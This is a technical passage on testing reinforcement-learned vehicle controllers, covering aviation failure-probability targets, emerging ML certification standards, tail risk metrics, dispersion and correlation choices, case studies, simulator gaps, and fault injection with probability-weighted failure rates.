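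Airliner regulators set the permitted probability according to how bad the failure would be. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains its scale in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular describes one accepted way of complying with the rules and is not itself binding. Its limits are average probabilities per flight hour:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability |
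|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly lower safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much lower safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure. The aim is for aircraft systems to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. European guidance uses the same limit for catastrophic failures, according to the training company Sassofia (2024).

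A controller that fails in 0.135 percent of one-hour flights would exceed the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures by a factor of more than a million. Part of this gap is reasonable, since an airliner carries passengers and a fleet flies for millions of hours. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because NASA's is the share of runs that miss a performance limit, while the FAA's probabilities refer to aircraft system failures and their effects on the aircraft and the people in it.

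Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours by counting failures alone is impractical, because it would take 2.3 billion simulated hours without a failure at 10 percent consumer risk. Manufacturers instead calculate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its components. If two independent flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, with very narrow exceptions, and says that calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable.

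This arithmetic does not work for design errors. If a neural network gives a dangerous command in some rare state, a second computer running the same network on the same inputs will give it too. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of checking that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them. The process has to be more rigorous when the possible effects of an error are worse.

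### Rules for learned components in late 2026

Conventional development assurance relies on tracing each part of the software back to a requirement, which is not directly possible for the weights of a neural network. The FAA acknowledges on its machine learning page, *Technical Discipline*, that traditional design assurance is not enough for these systems. SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard to fill the gap. According to their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It will go no higher than assurance level C, the level for functions whose failure would be major at worst.

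A landing policy trained by reinforcement learning would fall outside the standard because of its training method. The policy would also be above level C if losing control could destroy an aircraft with people on board. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE expected to publish the first issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. They plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and the page lists a separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, due in June 2027.

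The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is somewhat further along with reinforcement learning, though only in draft guidance. In June, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present, and took comments until 12 August. Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal for them in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of September. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. Meanwhile, it has applied its guidance to some certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design.

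None of this relaxes the targets. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) stated that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". A report for the US government, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concludes that certification processes still need significant advances before such systems can do safety-critical work. Among other methods, it assessed run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the learned component in flight and can switch to a simpler backup. This may be more practical for now because much of the safety case then depends on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can verify by established methods. In any case, a company that wants approval for a learned flight controller should agree with the regulator on what evidence is required before it begins testing.

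### Measuring the tail

A count of failed runs can settle whether a controller meets its requirement, but it gives no information about how bad the failures were or how close the other runs came. Suppose a lander makes 20 test descents, with these touchdown speeds in metres per second, in order:

0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 6.0

One run failed because it landed at 6.0 metres per second, above the limit of 2. In the table below, N is the number of runs, k is the number of failures and x(i) is the i-th lowest landing speed. The last column shows the results if that run had landed at 2.1 metres per second instead.

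| Measure | Formula | Worst run at 6.0 | Worst run at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability (estimate) | k / N | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 90th percentile | x(0.9N), rounding 0.9N up | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| CVaR, worst 10 percent | mean of the highest 0.1N speeds | 3.95 | 2.0 |
| Worst of N runs | x(N) | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Smallest signed margin | limit − x(N) | −4.0 | −0.1 |

The failure probability is the right measure for accepting or rejecting a controller when any failure means losing the vehicle. It can cover several limits at once, as well as outcomes with no natural measure of severity, such as running out of time. But it doesn't distinguish a failed landing at 2.1 metres per second from one at 6.0, or a barely acceptable landing at 1.9 from a gentle one at 0.7.

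A percentile is more useful for sizing hardware. If the landing legs must survive 99.865 percent of touchdowns, their designer needs the touchdown speed at that percentile. Hanson and Beard use percentiles this way for acceleration, heating and propellant. They warn that a spreadsheet's estimate of the 99.865th percentile from 2,000 runs will usually be too low. A percentile also doesn't reflect how extreme the runs beyond it are, which is why the 90th percentile is the same in both columns.

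CVaR does reflect those runs, so it suits cases where the harm grows with the size of the error, such as damage that costs more to repair after a harder landing. It can still meet the limit when a run fails, as in the last column, where it is exactly 2.0 even though one landing was too fast. Calculating it also requires a number for every run. A flight that times out in the air has no touchdown speed, and if the tester leaves that flight out, the CVaR may look better than it should.

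The worst of N runs is the first one to replay, because it may reveal a fault in the controller or the simulator. Its result is an unreliable score because it depends on luck and on the number of runs, so the worst of 20 runs cannot fairly be compared with the worst of 10,000.

The signed margin is the distance to the limit, positive for a success and negative for a failure. With several limits, the tester can divide each margin by its limit and take the smallest:

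margin = min(1 − miss/5, 1 − speed/2, 1 − tilt/10, 1 − rotation/5)

A lander that touches down 4 metres from its target at 1 metre per second, tilted by 9 degrees and rotating at 1 degree per second, succeeds with a margin of 0.1 because it has only a tenth of the tilt limit to spare. Margins show which limit is tightest, even when few runs fail. At the 95th percentile of Chowdhury and Joshi's successful landings, the rocket had 54 percent of its horizontal speed limit left, 27 percent of its vertical speed limit and 18 percent of its distance limit.

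The combined margin depends on how the tester scales the limits. A margin of −0.1 can mean that the lander exceeded the tilt limit by 10 percent, which may tip it over, or that it exceeded the distance limit by 10 percent, which may do no harm. The minimum also does not show how many limits a run broke, so the tester should keep the separate values for every run.

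## Choosing which conditions to vary

The Mars lander's requirement covers descents "drawn from the specified dispersions", so the tester next has to specify those dispersions. An unsafe controller can pass if their ranges are too narrow, and a good controller can fail in conditions it will never meet if they are too wide.

### Building the list

The list of conditions to vary should include every uncertain factor that affects how the vehicle moves. In *Learning About Ares I from Monte Carlo Simulation*, Hanson and Hall list 44 entries for Ares I, a NASA crew launcher then in preliminary design. The entries range from winds and sloshing propellant to the delay before the stages separate. Many cover several quantities; the accelerometer entry, for example, has four kinds of error on each axis.

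Some sources of variation are specific to landers. *Guidance, Navigation, and Control for NASA Lunar Pallet Lander* (Orphee, Hannan and colleagues) describes a design for putting a 300 kg rover within 100 metres of a target near a lunar pole. The thrust of the lander's solid-fuel braking motor varies with the temperature of its propellant. If the lander's centre of gravity is more than about a centimetre off the centreline, the resulting torque can overpower the small thrusters that control attitude, and uneven draining of the tanks can shift the centre of gravity during the descent. A test that varies only the lander's starting position would miss these effects.

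For each entry, the tester writes down a spread, the evidence for it and how often the simulation draws a new value. These are examples for a lander:

| Quantity | Spread | Evidence | New value for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry mass | Within 0.5 percent | Weighing | Vehicle |
| Engine thrust | Standard deviation of 1 percent | Test firings | Vehicle, with a smaller change each flight |
| Accelerometer bias | Maker's specification | Laboratory calibration | Flight |
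| Starting position and velocity | Covariance matrix | Navigation analysis | Flight |
| Wind | Atmosphere model | Past measurements | Flight, with gusts during it |

The tester should label a range as a guess if it was copied from another project or rounded to 10 percent for convenience. The tester should also check the list for double entries, such as the centre-of-gravity uncertainty that the X-33 simulation counted twice. Component faults can go on the same list, but choosing and timing them is a separate task.

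The shape of a distribution can matter as much as its limits. If the lander's mass is equally likely to lie anywhere within 5 percent of nominal, a tenth of the runs will have a mass more than 4.5 percent from nominal. If the mass follows a normal distribution with three standard deviations equal to 5 percent, only 0.7 percent of runs will be that far off. When the evidence supports only the limits, a uniform distribution is usually the more cautious choice, as long as the true value cannot lie outside them.

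### Quantities that vary together

*GzDRL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in the Gazebo robot simulator, scaled a vehicle's mass and moment of inertia independently, each by up to 10 percent. If a vehicle becomes heavier throughout, the ratio of the two stays the same, but independent scaling lets it fall 18 percent below nominal or rise 22 percent above. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026), which trains simulated robots to handle objects, scales the two together. Scaling them together would be wrong for a payload bolted to the end of a long arm, which raises the inertia by a larger percentage than the mass. The most reliable method is to vary the cause, such as the payload's mass and position, and calculate the properties it affects.

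Impossible combinations of conditions can produce failures that no real vehicle would have. In training, they may also teach a policy to ignore differences that matter, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026).

Leaving out a correlation can also hide failures. Suppose that a lander's altitude estimate has two errors, one from its starting position and one from its velocity, each with a standard deviation of 10 metres. With a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the total error is

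10² + 10² + 2 × ρ × 10 × 10

If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 14.1 metres and, if normally distributed, exceeds 42.4 metres in one direction in 0.135 percent of runs. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is 19.0 metres and the total exceeds 42.4 metres in 1.3 percent of runs. With a correlation of −0.8, the errors largely cancel, and a test that treats them as independent would be too harsh.

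To generate such a pair, the tester draws two independent standard normal numbers, a and b. The tester uses a for the first error and ρ × a + √(1 − ρ²) × b for the second, then multiplies each by its standard deviation. For more than two quantities, a covariance matrix holds the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair. NASA (1969) used covariance matrices for navigation errors when it simulated the Apollo 10 rendezvous.

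### Random draws, sweeps and corner cases

Only random draws from realistic distributions give a direct estimate of the failure rate, so they should form the main test campaign. A one-at-a-time sweep moves a single parameter across its range and leaves the rest at nominal. It needs few runs and shows which parameters matter most, but it can miss failures that occur only when two parameters change together. Suppose a lander can tolerate losing up to 8 percent of its thrust-to-weight ratio. It survives either 5 percent extra mass or a 5 percent loss of thrust, but with both it loses 9.5 percent of the ratio and crashes.

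A corner case sets every parameter to one end of its range. Such cases are good at exposing weaknesses, but Hanson and Hall point out that it is hard to determine how improbable a combination of extremes is. The number of corners also doubles with each added parameter. Eight parameters give 256 corners, which is manageable, but 44 give about 18 trillion.

Random draws almost never come near a corner. If eight parameters are uniform and independent, the chance that all of them fall in the outer tenth of their ranges is 1 in 100 million. This is a reason to test some corners separately and to leave those tests out of the failure-rate calculation. The worst case can also be in the middle of a range. For example, a vehicle may shake most when its natural frequency matches the timing of the controller's corrections.

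### Heavy, slow vehicles and light, fast ones

Hanson and Beard distinguish two kinds of unknown. Some quantities vary at random from flight to flight, like the change in the wind after the last measurement before launch. Others, like an aerodynamic coefficient, have a single true value that hardly changes but nobody knows. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Engineers will learn some unknown values before launch by weighing the parts and firing the engines on a test stand.

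Hanson and Beard build a few fixed vehicle models from the quantities that engineers will know before launch, rather than drawing every quantity afresh in each run. The heavy/slow model has the worst payload performance that the design must cover, and the light/fast model has the highest heating, acceleration and air loads. They then run a separate campaign for each model, varying only what will still be unknown on flight day.

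To build the heavy/slow model, they first calculate how much each quantity affects the payload. Suppose that one standard deviation of the motor's burn rate costs 300 kg of payload, one of dry mass costs 200 kg and one of drag costs 100 kg. If the effects are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

√(300² + 200² + 100²) = 374 kg

To cover 99.73 percent of the vehicles that the factory might produce, the model needs a shortfall 2.78 times as large, or 1,041 kg. Many combinations of burn rate, dry mass and drag would give this shortfall, and Hanson and Beard choose the most probable one. If all three quantities follow normal distributions, that combination puts the burn rate 2.23 standard deviations from nominal, the dry mass 1.49 and the drag 0.74. Setting all three to 2.78 standard deviations would give a shortfall of 1,669 kg, which only about four vehicles in a million would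 reach.

The heavy/slow vehicle must be able to deliver its payload in the coldest month, and the light/fast one must be able to withstand its loads in summer, when the solid motor burns fastest. Hanson and Hall ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of vehicle, mission and month they needed.

Hanson and Beard make an exception for quantities that mainly affect flight control, such as aerodynamic moments, vibration and sloshing. They leave these in the random draws, even though most have fixed true values, because the controller has to handle many combinations and its response is very nonlinear. They also advise testing each one separately, because the vehicle may be highly sensitive to a quantity whose true value turns out to be bad, and every flight would then have that value.

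### How a pooled failure rate can hide a bad vehicle

Suppose that one possible vehicle in ten has an unlucky combination of fixed properties and fails in 1 percent of runs, while the others fail in 0.01 percent. A campaign that draws a new vehicle for every run would find a failure rate of

0.1 × 1 percent + 0.9 × 0.01 percent = 0.109 percent

This is below the limit of 0.135 percent, so with enough runs the design would pass. But the bad vehicle fails over seven times as often as the requirement allows. Over 100 flights, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure, compared with 1 percent for any of the others.

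The pooled rate is a fair measure of expected losses for someone who buys a large fleet and cannot tell the vehicles apart. It is the wrong measure if every vehicle has to meet the requirement, or if the project will build only one vehicle and fly it repeatedly.

A test campaign with two levels keeps an average from hiding a bad vehicle. The tester draws a set of vehicles, flies each one many times with new winds and sensor errors, and calculates a failure rate for each. If a tenth of vehicles are bad, a set of 30 has a 4 percent chance of including none of them. In 1,000 simulated flights each, a bad vehicle should fail about ten times, and most good ones should not fail at all. The same applies to training seeds, because an average over several trained policies can hide a bad one.

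### Testing on the training ranges

The domain randomization ranges used to train a learned controller are already in the simulator, but reusing them as the test dispersions also reuses any mistakes in them. If the designers assumed that the lander's mass would stay within 5 percent of nominal and the real one is 8 percent heavier, neither the training nor the test will include a lander that heavy. The controller will probably still do well in the test, because it was trained on the same ranges.

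Suppose the lander's policy was trained on masses within 5 percent of nominal. Random tests inside that range show whether training worked, since the policy has to handle new combinations of familiar conditions. Tests with several parameters at their limits together show whether it can also handle combinations that were rare in training. Tests at 7, 10 and 15 percent show whether performance declines gradually or collapses if the assumed range was too narrow. A failure at 15 percent does not breach the requirement if the lander's mass can never be that far from nominal, but a sudden collapse at 6 percent would be a serious warning.

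In *GzDRL*, one policy trained with fixed parameters and another with parameters that changed every 10 episodes. The first averaged a reward of 428 in training, and the second averaged 398. In 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters, the first averaged 440 and the second 643. This is good evidence for randomized training, but the test conditions resembled those the second policy trained in, so the result doesn't show how either policy would perform under larger changes.

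Widening the training ranges helps only up to a point. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three widths of training range for a walking robot. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training on narrow ranges, 0.20 on intermediate ones and 0.27 on wide ones. A policy trained on very wide ranges may become too cautious in ordinary conditions. The study also set a separate range for testing outside the training conditions, which is good practice.

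The tester should base the test ranges on evidence about the vehicle and include some conditions that were constant in training, such as sensor delay. Otherwise, the tester should state that the result applies only to the distribution tested, as Chowdhury and Joshi do for their success rate.

### Random plants and corner cases in a powertrain

In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) tested three controllers both inside and at the edge of the training range. The controllers had to damp the vibration that follows a sudden torque change in a car's powertrain, where the gears have backlash, a small gap that closes with a knock. One was a classical controller derived from a linear model, one was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the third added a learned correction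 to the classical command.

Training varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the size of the gap by up to 50 percent either way, along with two target levels. Yonezawa and colleagues trained five policies of each learned type. They tested each policy on 100 random versions of the powertrain, for 500 runs per method, and then on all 256 corners of the ranges, for 1,280 runs per method. The table gives the tracking error, which is the square root of the summed squared errors over a run, as a mean and standard deviation:

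| Controller | Nominal model | Random powertrains | Corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.59 | 0.65 ± 0.50 | 1.67 ± 1.31 |
| Learned | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 0.95 ± 0.34 | 1.48 ± 0.66 |
| Classical with learned correction | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.70 ± 0.31 | 1.09 ± 0.41 |
| No control | 2.69 | 2.03 ± 1.21 | 3.60 ± 1.71 |

The classical controller had the lowest average error on the nominal model and on random powertrains, but the highest of the three controllers at the corners. Its error was 2.6 times as large at the corners as on random powertrains, compared with about 1.6 times for both learned controllers. Its large standard deviation in the random test was already a sign that it did badly on some powertrains.

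Testing one extreme case would not have been enough to rank the controllers. In one such case, the classical controller's error was 3.38, against 1.19 with the learned correction. In another, with most of the parameters at their opposite limits, the classical controller's error was slightly lower, at 1.49 against 1.65 with the correction.

The corners are part of the training range, so the study does not show how the policies behave beyond it. But each policy trained for only 500 episodes, and if the draws were uniform and independent, it almost certainly never practised with all eight quantities near their limits. Yonezawa and colleagues report average errors and set no pass limit, so the results do not give a failure rate. The corner average gives all 256 combinations equal weight, however unlikely each one is.

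### A stunt turn outside its training conditions

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, varied conditions that training had kept fixed. The controller performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. The learned part is a schedule with commands for five phases and the conditions for switching between them. Its developers had refined this schedule on dry asphalt from one starting state, and reported a success rate of 90.11 percent.

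The new test ran 1,152 simulated trials, covering every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, four reverse speeds at which steering begins, three heading angles at which counter-steering begins, day or night, and three lengths of recording after the turn. The controller passed if the car turned to within 10 degrees of 180 and had almost stopped rotating and sliding by the end. It completed the turn in 18.7 percent of trials and passed in 16.9 percent, so almost all of the drop from 90 percent came from the conditions rather than the extra rule about settling.

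The pass rate ranged from 0 to 56.2 percent, varying with the reverse speed and the heading angle at the switch. At 10 metres per second, the controller passed at least 37.5 percent of trials at each of the three angles. At 6 metres per second, it passed 43.8 percent at 75 degrees and none at the other two angles. Switching later helped at 10 metres per second but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6. Testing the angles at only one speed would therefore have led to the wrong choice of angle for the other.

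The starting state mattered even more. When the manoeuvre began 0.5 seconds after the simulator placed the car on the road, the controller failed every trial. With waits of 2.5 to 6.5 seconds, it passed 17.0 to 27.1 percent of trials. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was still settling on its suspension after half a second.

The grid gives every combination equal weight, and it varies reverse speed and heading angle, which are settings of the controller itself. The 16.9 percent pass rate therefore doesn't estimate how often the turn would work on real roads. Half of the twelve pairs of settings never passed, which lowers the overall rate. With the best pair, the controller passed 54 of 96 trials. The 24 trials with the shortest wait all failed, so it passed 54 of the other 72, or 75 percent. This is still well below 90 percent, so the controller is sensitive to conditions as well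 as to its settings.

The time of day and the length of the recording should have had no effect on the turn, and they had almost none. Including a parameter that should have no effect is an easy way to check the test software. The grid also contained the common mistake of changing two conditions together. Only 4.9 percent of trials in fog passed, but in those trials the car was already rolling when the manoeuvre began, so the effect of the fog is unknown.

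### What the simulator leaves out

Dispersing the numbers in a model cannot make up for a force the model leaves out. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a motorized cart, one using a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and the other using a simplified linear model without damping, the friction-like resistance that grows with speed. Both policies balanced the pendulum in simulation.

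On the real cart, the policy from the simplified model failed in three of five attempts, with the first two ending within about five seconds. In the two attempts that didn't fail, it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds, but with constant shaking. The policy from the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered when taps tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

Xu and Tran say that omitting the cart's damping from the simplified model was probably a main cause of the failure, although the model left out other effects too. The omission had looked safe because changing the damping had little effect on the pendulum when no controller was running. With the failed policy in control, damping ranked fifth of 12 parameters by influence on the motion, compared with ninth under the better policy. Engineers should therefore repeat the sensitivity analysis with the trained controller running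 before they drop a term from the model or decide not to vary it.

A more detailed simulator helps, but may not reveal the whole problem. When Xu and Tran ran the weaker policy in their detailed model, it still balanced the pendulum, and the cart strayed only slightly past its position limit. In work by Yonezawa and colleagues, the purely learned controller beat the classical one at the simulated corners, but on a test bench its error was about 50 percent higher in both configurations they tried. They suspect actuator friction and nonlinear springs, which the simulator left out.

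Comparing the simulator with even a few real runs can expose such errors. Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns with a real car, and both came within 10 degrees of a half turn, as the simulator had predicted. But the simulated car's sideways acceleration peaked at 17 metres per second squared, while the real car's never exceeded 4.9. The simulated car also rolled by only 0.25 degrees, compared with about 2 degrees or more for the real one. The real car was slower, which explains its lower acceleration but not its larger roll, so the simulated suspension is probably too stiff. This makes the failures at the half-second start somewhat doubtful too, because they may depend on how the same suspension settles.

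Errors outside the vehicle model can matter just as much. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding (2018) at NASA's Glenn Research Center found that past predictions of launcher reliability, including those for the Space Shuttle, had proved optimistic. The predictions relied mainly on component reliability, but hardware failures made up only 8.8 percent of the root causes that Williams and colleagues identified in past accidents and near misses. Inadequate testing, engineering errors and mistakes in following procedures were each more common.

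In one of the cases, a Titan IV rocket's upper stage lost control because someone had entered a wrong constant in the flight software. The engineers had tested the software with default values instead of the flight values. A Monte Carlo campaign with the correct constant would also have missed the error, however many runs it had. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and experts assigned the causes in hindsight. The predictions did not come from controller simulations, but both methods include only the failures that somebody has put into the model.

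Suppose engineers estimate from simulations that a controller fails in 0.05 percent of flights, but they see a 1 percent chance that the simulator lacks an effect that would make half of all flights fail. That possibility adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of the first flight, ten times the simulated rate. More runs in the same simulator will not reduce this added risk, but hardware tests can.

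## Injecting component faults

Dispersed tests randomly vary conditions such as mass and wind but assume that every part of the vehicle works. A lander with a dead thruster or a biased radar behaves quite differently, so these tests do not show how a controller would handle such faults. Testers therefore inject faults into simulations far more often than they would occur in a real vehicle, and correct for the higher fault rate when they calculate the overall failure rate.

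### Choosing faults and writing them as equations

The list of faults should start from the vehicle's parts and the ways each can fail. A list that starts from the simulator tends to contain whatever is easy to program. For the control surfaces of large aircraft, Karakaya and Luckner, in *Effizientes Testen und Bewerten von Systemfehlern bei automatischer Landung*, summarize the failures that EASA's guidance tells manufacturers to consider:

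- the surface jams in one position;
- it stops responding to commands;
- it oscillates;
- it can no longer travel its full range;
- it runs to its limit at full speed; or
- the controls become stiff.

Most actuator faults fit a single equation, which Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, gives in a survey of 172 publications on road vehicles:

delivered command = ε × intended command + offset

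The effectiveness ε is 1 for a healthy actuator and 0 for one that does not respond to commands. The table below covers the common cases, along with delays and sensor faults. The intended command is u, the true value of a measured quantity is y, and u_f and y_f are their faulty versions.

| Fault | Equation | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of effectiveness | u_f = εu | ε is between 0 and 1 |
| Stuck actuator | u_f = c | c is the position where it sticks |
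| Reduced range | u_f = u, but never above L | L is below the healthy limit |
| Reduced bandwidth | du_f/dt = (u − u_f)/σ | σ, the response time, is longer than normal |
| Delay | y_f(t) = y(t − d) | d is the delay |
| Sensor bias | y_f = y + b | b is constant, or grows if the sensor drifts |
| Sensor dropout | y_f = 0, or the last good reading | Each reading drops out with probability p |

If the engines deliver only 80 percent of the commanded thrust, the simple lander law, with its gain of 2,000, must command 9,275 newtons to produce the required 7,420. It does so only when the lander is descending 0.93 metres per second too fast. A velocity reading that is 0.5 metres per second too high makes the lander descend 0.5 metres per second too fast, with no measured error for the controller to correct. Neither fault makes the lander unstable, but a delay can. If each reading arrives one update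 late, the highest stable gain falls from 20,000 to 10,000. At a gain of 2,000, the lander becomes unstable once the readings are 1.6 seconds late.

An actuator with reduced bandwidth still reaches the commanded position, but more slowly. Testers have applied this fault to the flaps of a re-entry vehicle. An actuator with a response time of 0.15 seconds completes 74 percent of a commanded change within one 0.2-second update, while one with a response time of 1 second completes only 18 percent.

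The tester also has to state exactly which quantity the fault reduces. A propeller's thrust rises with the square of its speed, so a 20 percent loss of speed reduces thrust by 36 percent. If a rotor is producing 40 percent of its maximum thrust, halving its effectiveness cuts that to 20 percent, but halving its maximum thrust has no effect until the controller commands more than 50 percent of the original maximum.

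In Stolte's survey, 66 publications cover a wheel with no drive or brake torque and 54 cover a reduced torque range, but few cover faults that change over time. These faults are worth testing because a loose connector can produce a fault that comes and goes. A controller that has adapted to the fault will respond incorrectly each time the part recovers.

### Onset time and severity

A realistic fault changes the physics of the simulation. The framework in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) alters a simulated robot's actuator gains, joint constraints and sensor readings while the robot is moving, instead of only adding noise to its commands. Command noise alone would not reproduce a loose joint that sags under load.

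A controller test also has to inject faults during the flight. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested fault detectors on a learned policy for a simple lunar lander. They injected actuator faults live, because each wrong thrust changes the rest of the flight, but added noise, dropouts and delays to recordings of healthy flights. Editing a recording can be enough to test a detector, but it can't test a controller, because the recording doesn't show how the controller would respond to the bad readings.

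Mittag and colleagues recorded the commanded and executed actions separately, which is also good practice because many policies receive their own previous command as an input. If the simulator instead returns the action that the broken actuator carried out, the policy receives information about the fault that it might not have in flight.

*Launch Vehicle Abort Analysis for Failures Leading to Loss of Control* (Hanson, Hill and Beard) describes Monte Carlo campaigns for NASA's Ares I in which every simulated flight had a particular failure at a random time, along with all the usual dispersions. The timing of the failure matters because a rocket that loses control is in most danger when the air loads are high, and it turns fastest near the end of a stage, when it has burned most of its propellant.

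Starting every fault at the same time is convenient for comparing two controllers, but it can give a badly wrong failure rate. Suppose a descent lasts 50 seconds and no controller can recover from an engine fault in the last five. A test that starts every fault at 10 seconds will miss this problem, whereas if the fault is equally likely to start at any moment, at least 10 percent of the faults will cause a failed run. If engineers know when real faults tend to start, the test should follow that pattern, since some engines are most likely to fail at ignition.

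As with dispersions, the tester should try faults at several levels of severity, including some beyond the training range, and work out the level at which no controller could save the vehicle.

### Combinations of faults

An aircraft with 12 control surfaces can lose one surface in 12 ways, two in 66 ways and three in 220 ways. Karakaya and Luckner shorten such lists of failures by removing duplicates and mirror images, since losing a surface on the left wing has much the same effect as losing its counterpart on the right. In a small example with four data channels that each drive two of four surfaces, they cut 16 combinations of channel failures to four. These four leave out the loss of all four surfaces, which two pairs of channels would cause, so a tester would have to simulate that case separately or count it as a lost aircraft.

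With a learned controller, it is less safe to test a fault on one side of the aircraft and assume the other side would give the mirror-image result. Even if the aircraft is symmetrical, ordinary training doesn't force the network to respond to a fault on the left exactly as it would to one on the right. The tester should run both sides unless the network's design guarantees symmetrical responses.

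Independent failures rarely coincide, but Karakaya and Luckner point out that one broken cable can cut off several control surfaces at once, so losing them together is as likely as the cable breaking. In their simulations of a large unmanned aircraft, one of the worst channel failures led to an unsatisfactory landing.

### Whether the controller knows about the fault

A controller can receive information about a fault directly, infer it from the vehicle's motion, or fly without it. The test should match whichever of these cases will apply in flight.

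The policy in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives as input which surface is stuck and at what fraction of its full deflection. The study assumes that a diagnosis module supplies this information by comparing the commanded and measured positions. A test that gives the policy the true values from the simulator leaves out diagnosis delays and errors. The resulting success rate is therefore an upper limit for the whole system, unless wrong information happens to help.

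*FT-WBC* (2026), a study of a legged robot that also handles objects, reports that injecting faults during training was far from enough on its own. The study adds a network that estimates the probability of a fault in each of 12 leg joints. The policy gets the true fault labels for the first 3,000 rounds of training, because the network's early estimates would disrupt its learning, and gets the estimates after that. A tester would have to give the policy the estimates from the start of the test.

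*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) uses the strictest version of fault injection, in which faults appear only after training and the controller gets no signal that they exist. This tests how a controller handles unexpected faults, but it is too strict for judging a vehicle that will carry a working fault monitor.

### Weighting the results by fault probability

Suppose that one flight in 500 has a fault. A campaign of 10,000 runs at this rate would include about 20 faults, and a controller that fails in 5 percent of faulted runs would produce about one failure, far too few to measure the 5 percent rate. If the tester instead injects a fault into half of the runs, as the Mars landing study did with weakened engines, about 250 of those 5,000 runs will fail.

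The drawback is that the raw failure rate from such a campaign has no direct meaning. To get the rate for real flights, the tester calculates a separate failure rate for each fault state, including the state with no fault, and weights it by the probability of that state:

P(failure) = Σ P(state) × P(failure given that state)

Consider a classical controller that fails in 0.01 percent of runs without a fault and 40 percent of runs with one, and a learned controller that fails in 0.2 percent and 5 percent. At one fault per 500 flights, the totals are

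classical: 0.998 × 0.01 + 0.002 × 40 = 0.09 percent

learned: 0.998 × 0.2 + 0.002 × 5 = 0.21 percent

The classical controller is safer overall, even though it handles faults eight times worse. At one fault per 50 flights, the order reverses:

classical: 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 40 = 0.81 percent

learned: 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.30 percent

The two are equal when the probability of a fault, p, satisfies

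p / (1 − p) = (0.2 − 0.01) / (40 − 5) = 0.0054

which is about one fault in 185 flights. A campaign with faults in half of its runs would give unweighted failure rates of 20 percent for the classical controller and 2.6 percent for the learned one, and a reader could easily conclude that the learned one was much safer.

Splitting the total by state also shows what to improve. At one fault per 500 flights, faults cause 89 percent of the classical controller's failures but only 5 percent of the learned controller's. The classical controller would therefore benefit most from better fault handling, while the learned one needs to become more reliable in ordinary flights.

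Engineers have to get the fault probability from outside the simulation, usually from component tests and service records. If they know only that it lies between one in 100 and one in 500, they cannot tell which of these two controllers is safer, and more simulated flights will not help. They should report the totals for both ends of the range.

The probability also depends on how long a fault can go unnoticed. For automatic landing systems, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) advises manufacturers to specify in the manuals any checks and inspection intervals that their failure calculations depend on. Suppose a backup sensor fails once in 10,000 hours. If the crew checks it before every one-hour flight, the chance that it fails during a flight is about 0.01 percent. If mechanics check it only every 100 hours, it is already broken at the start of about 0.5 percent of flights.

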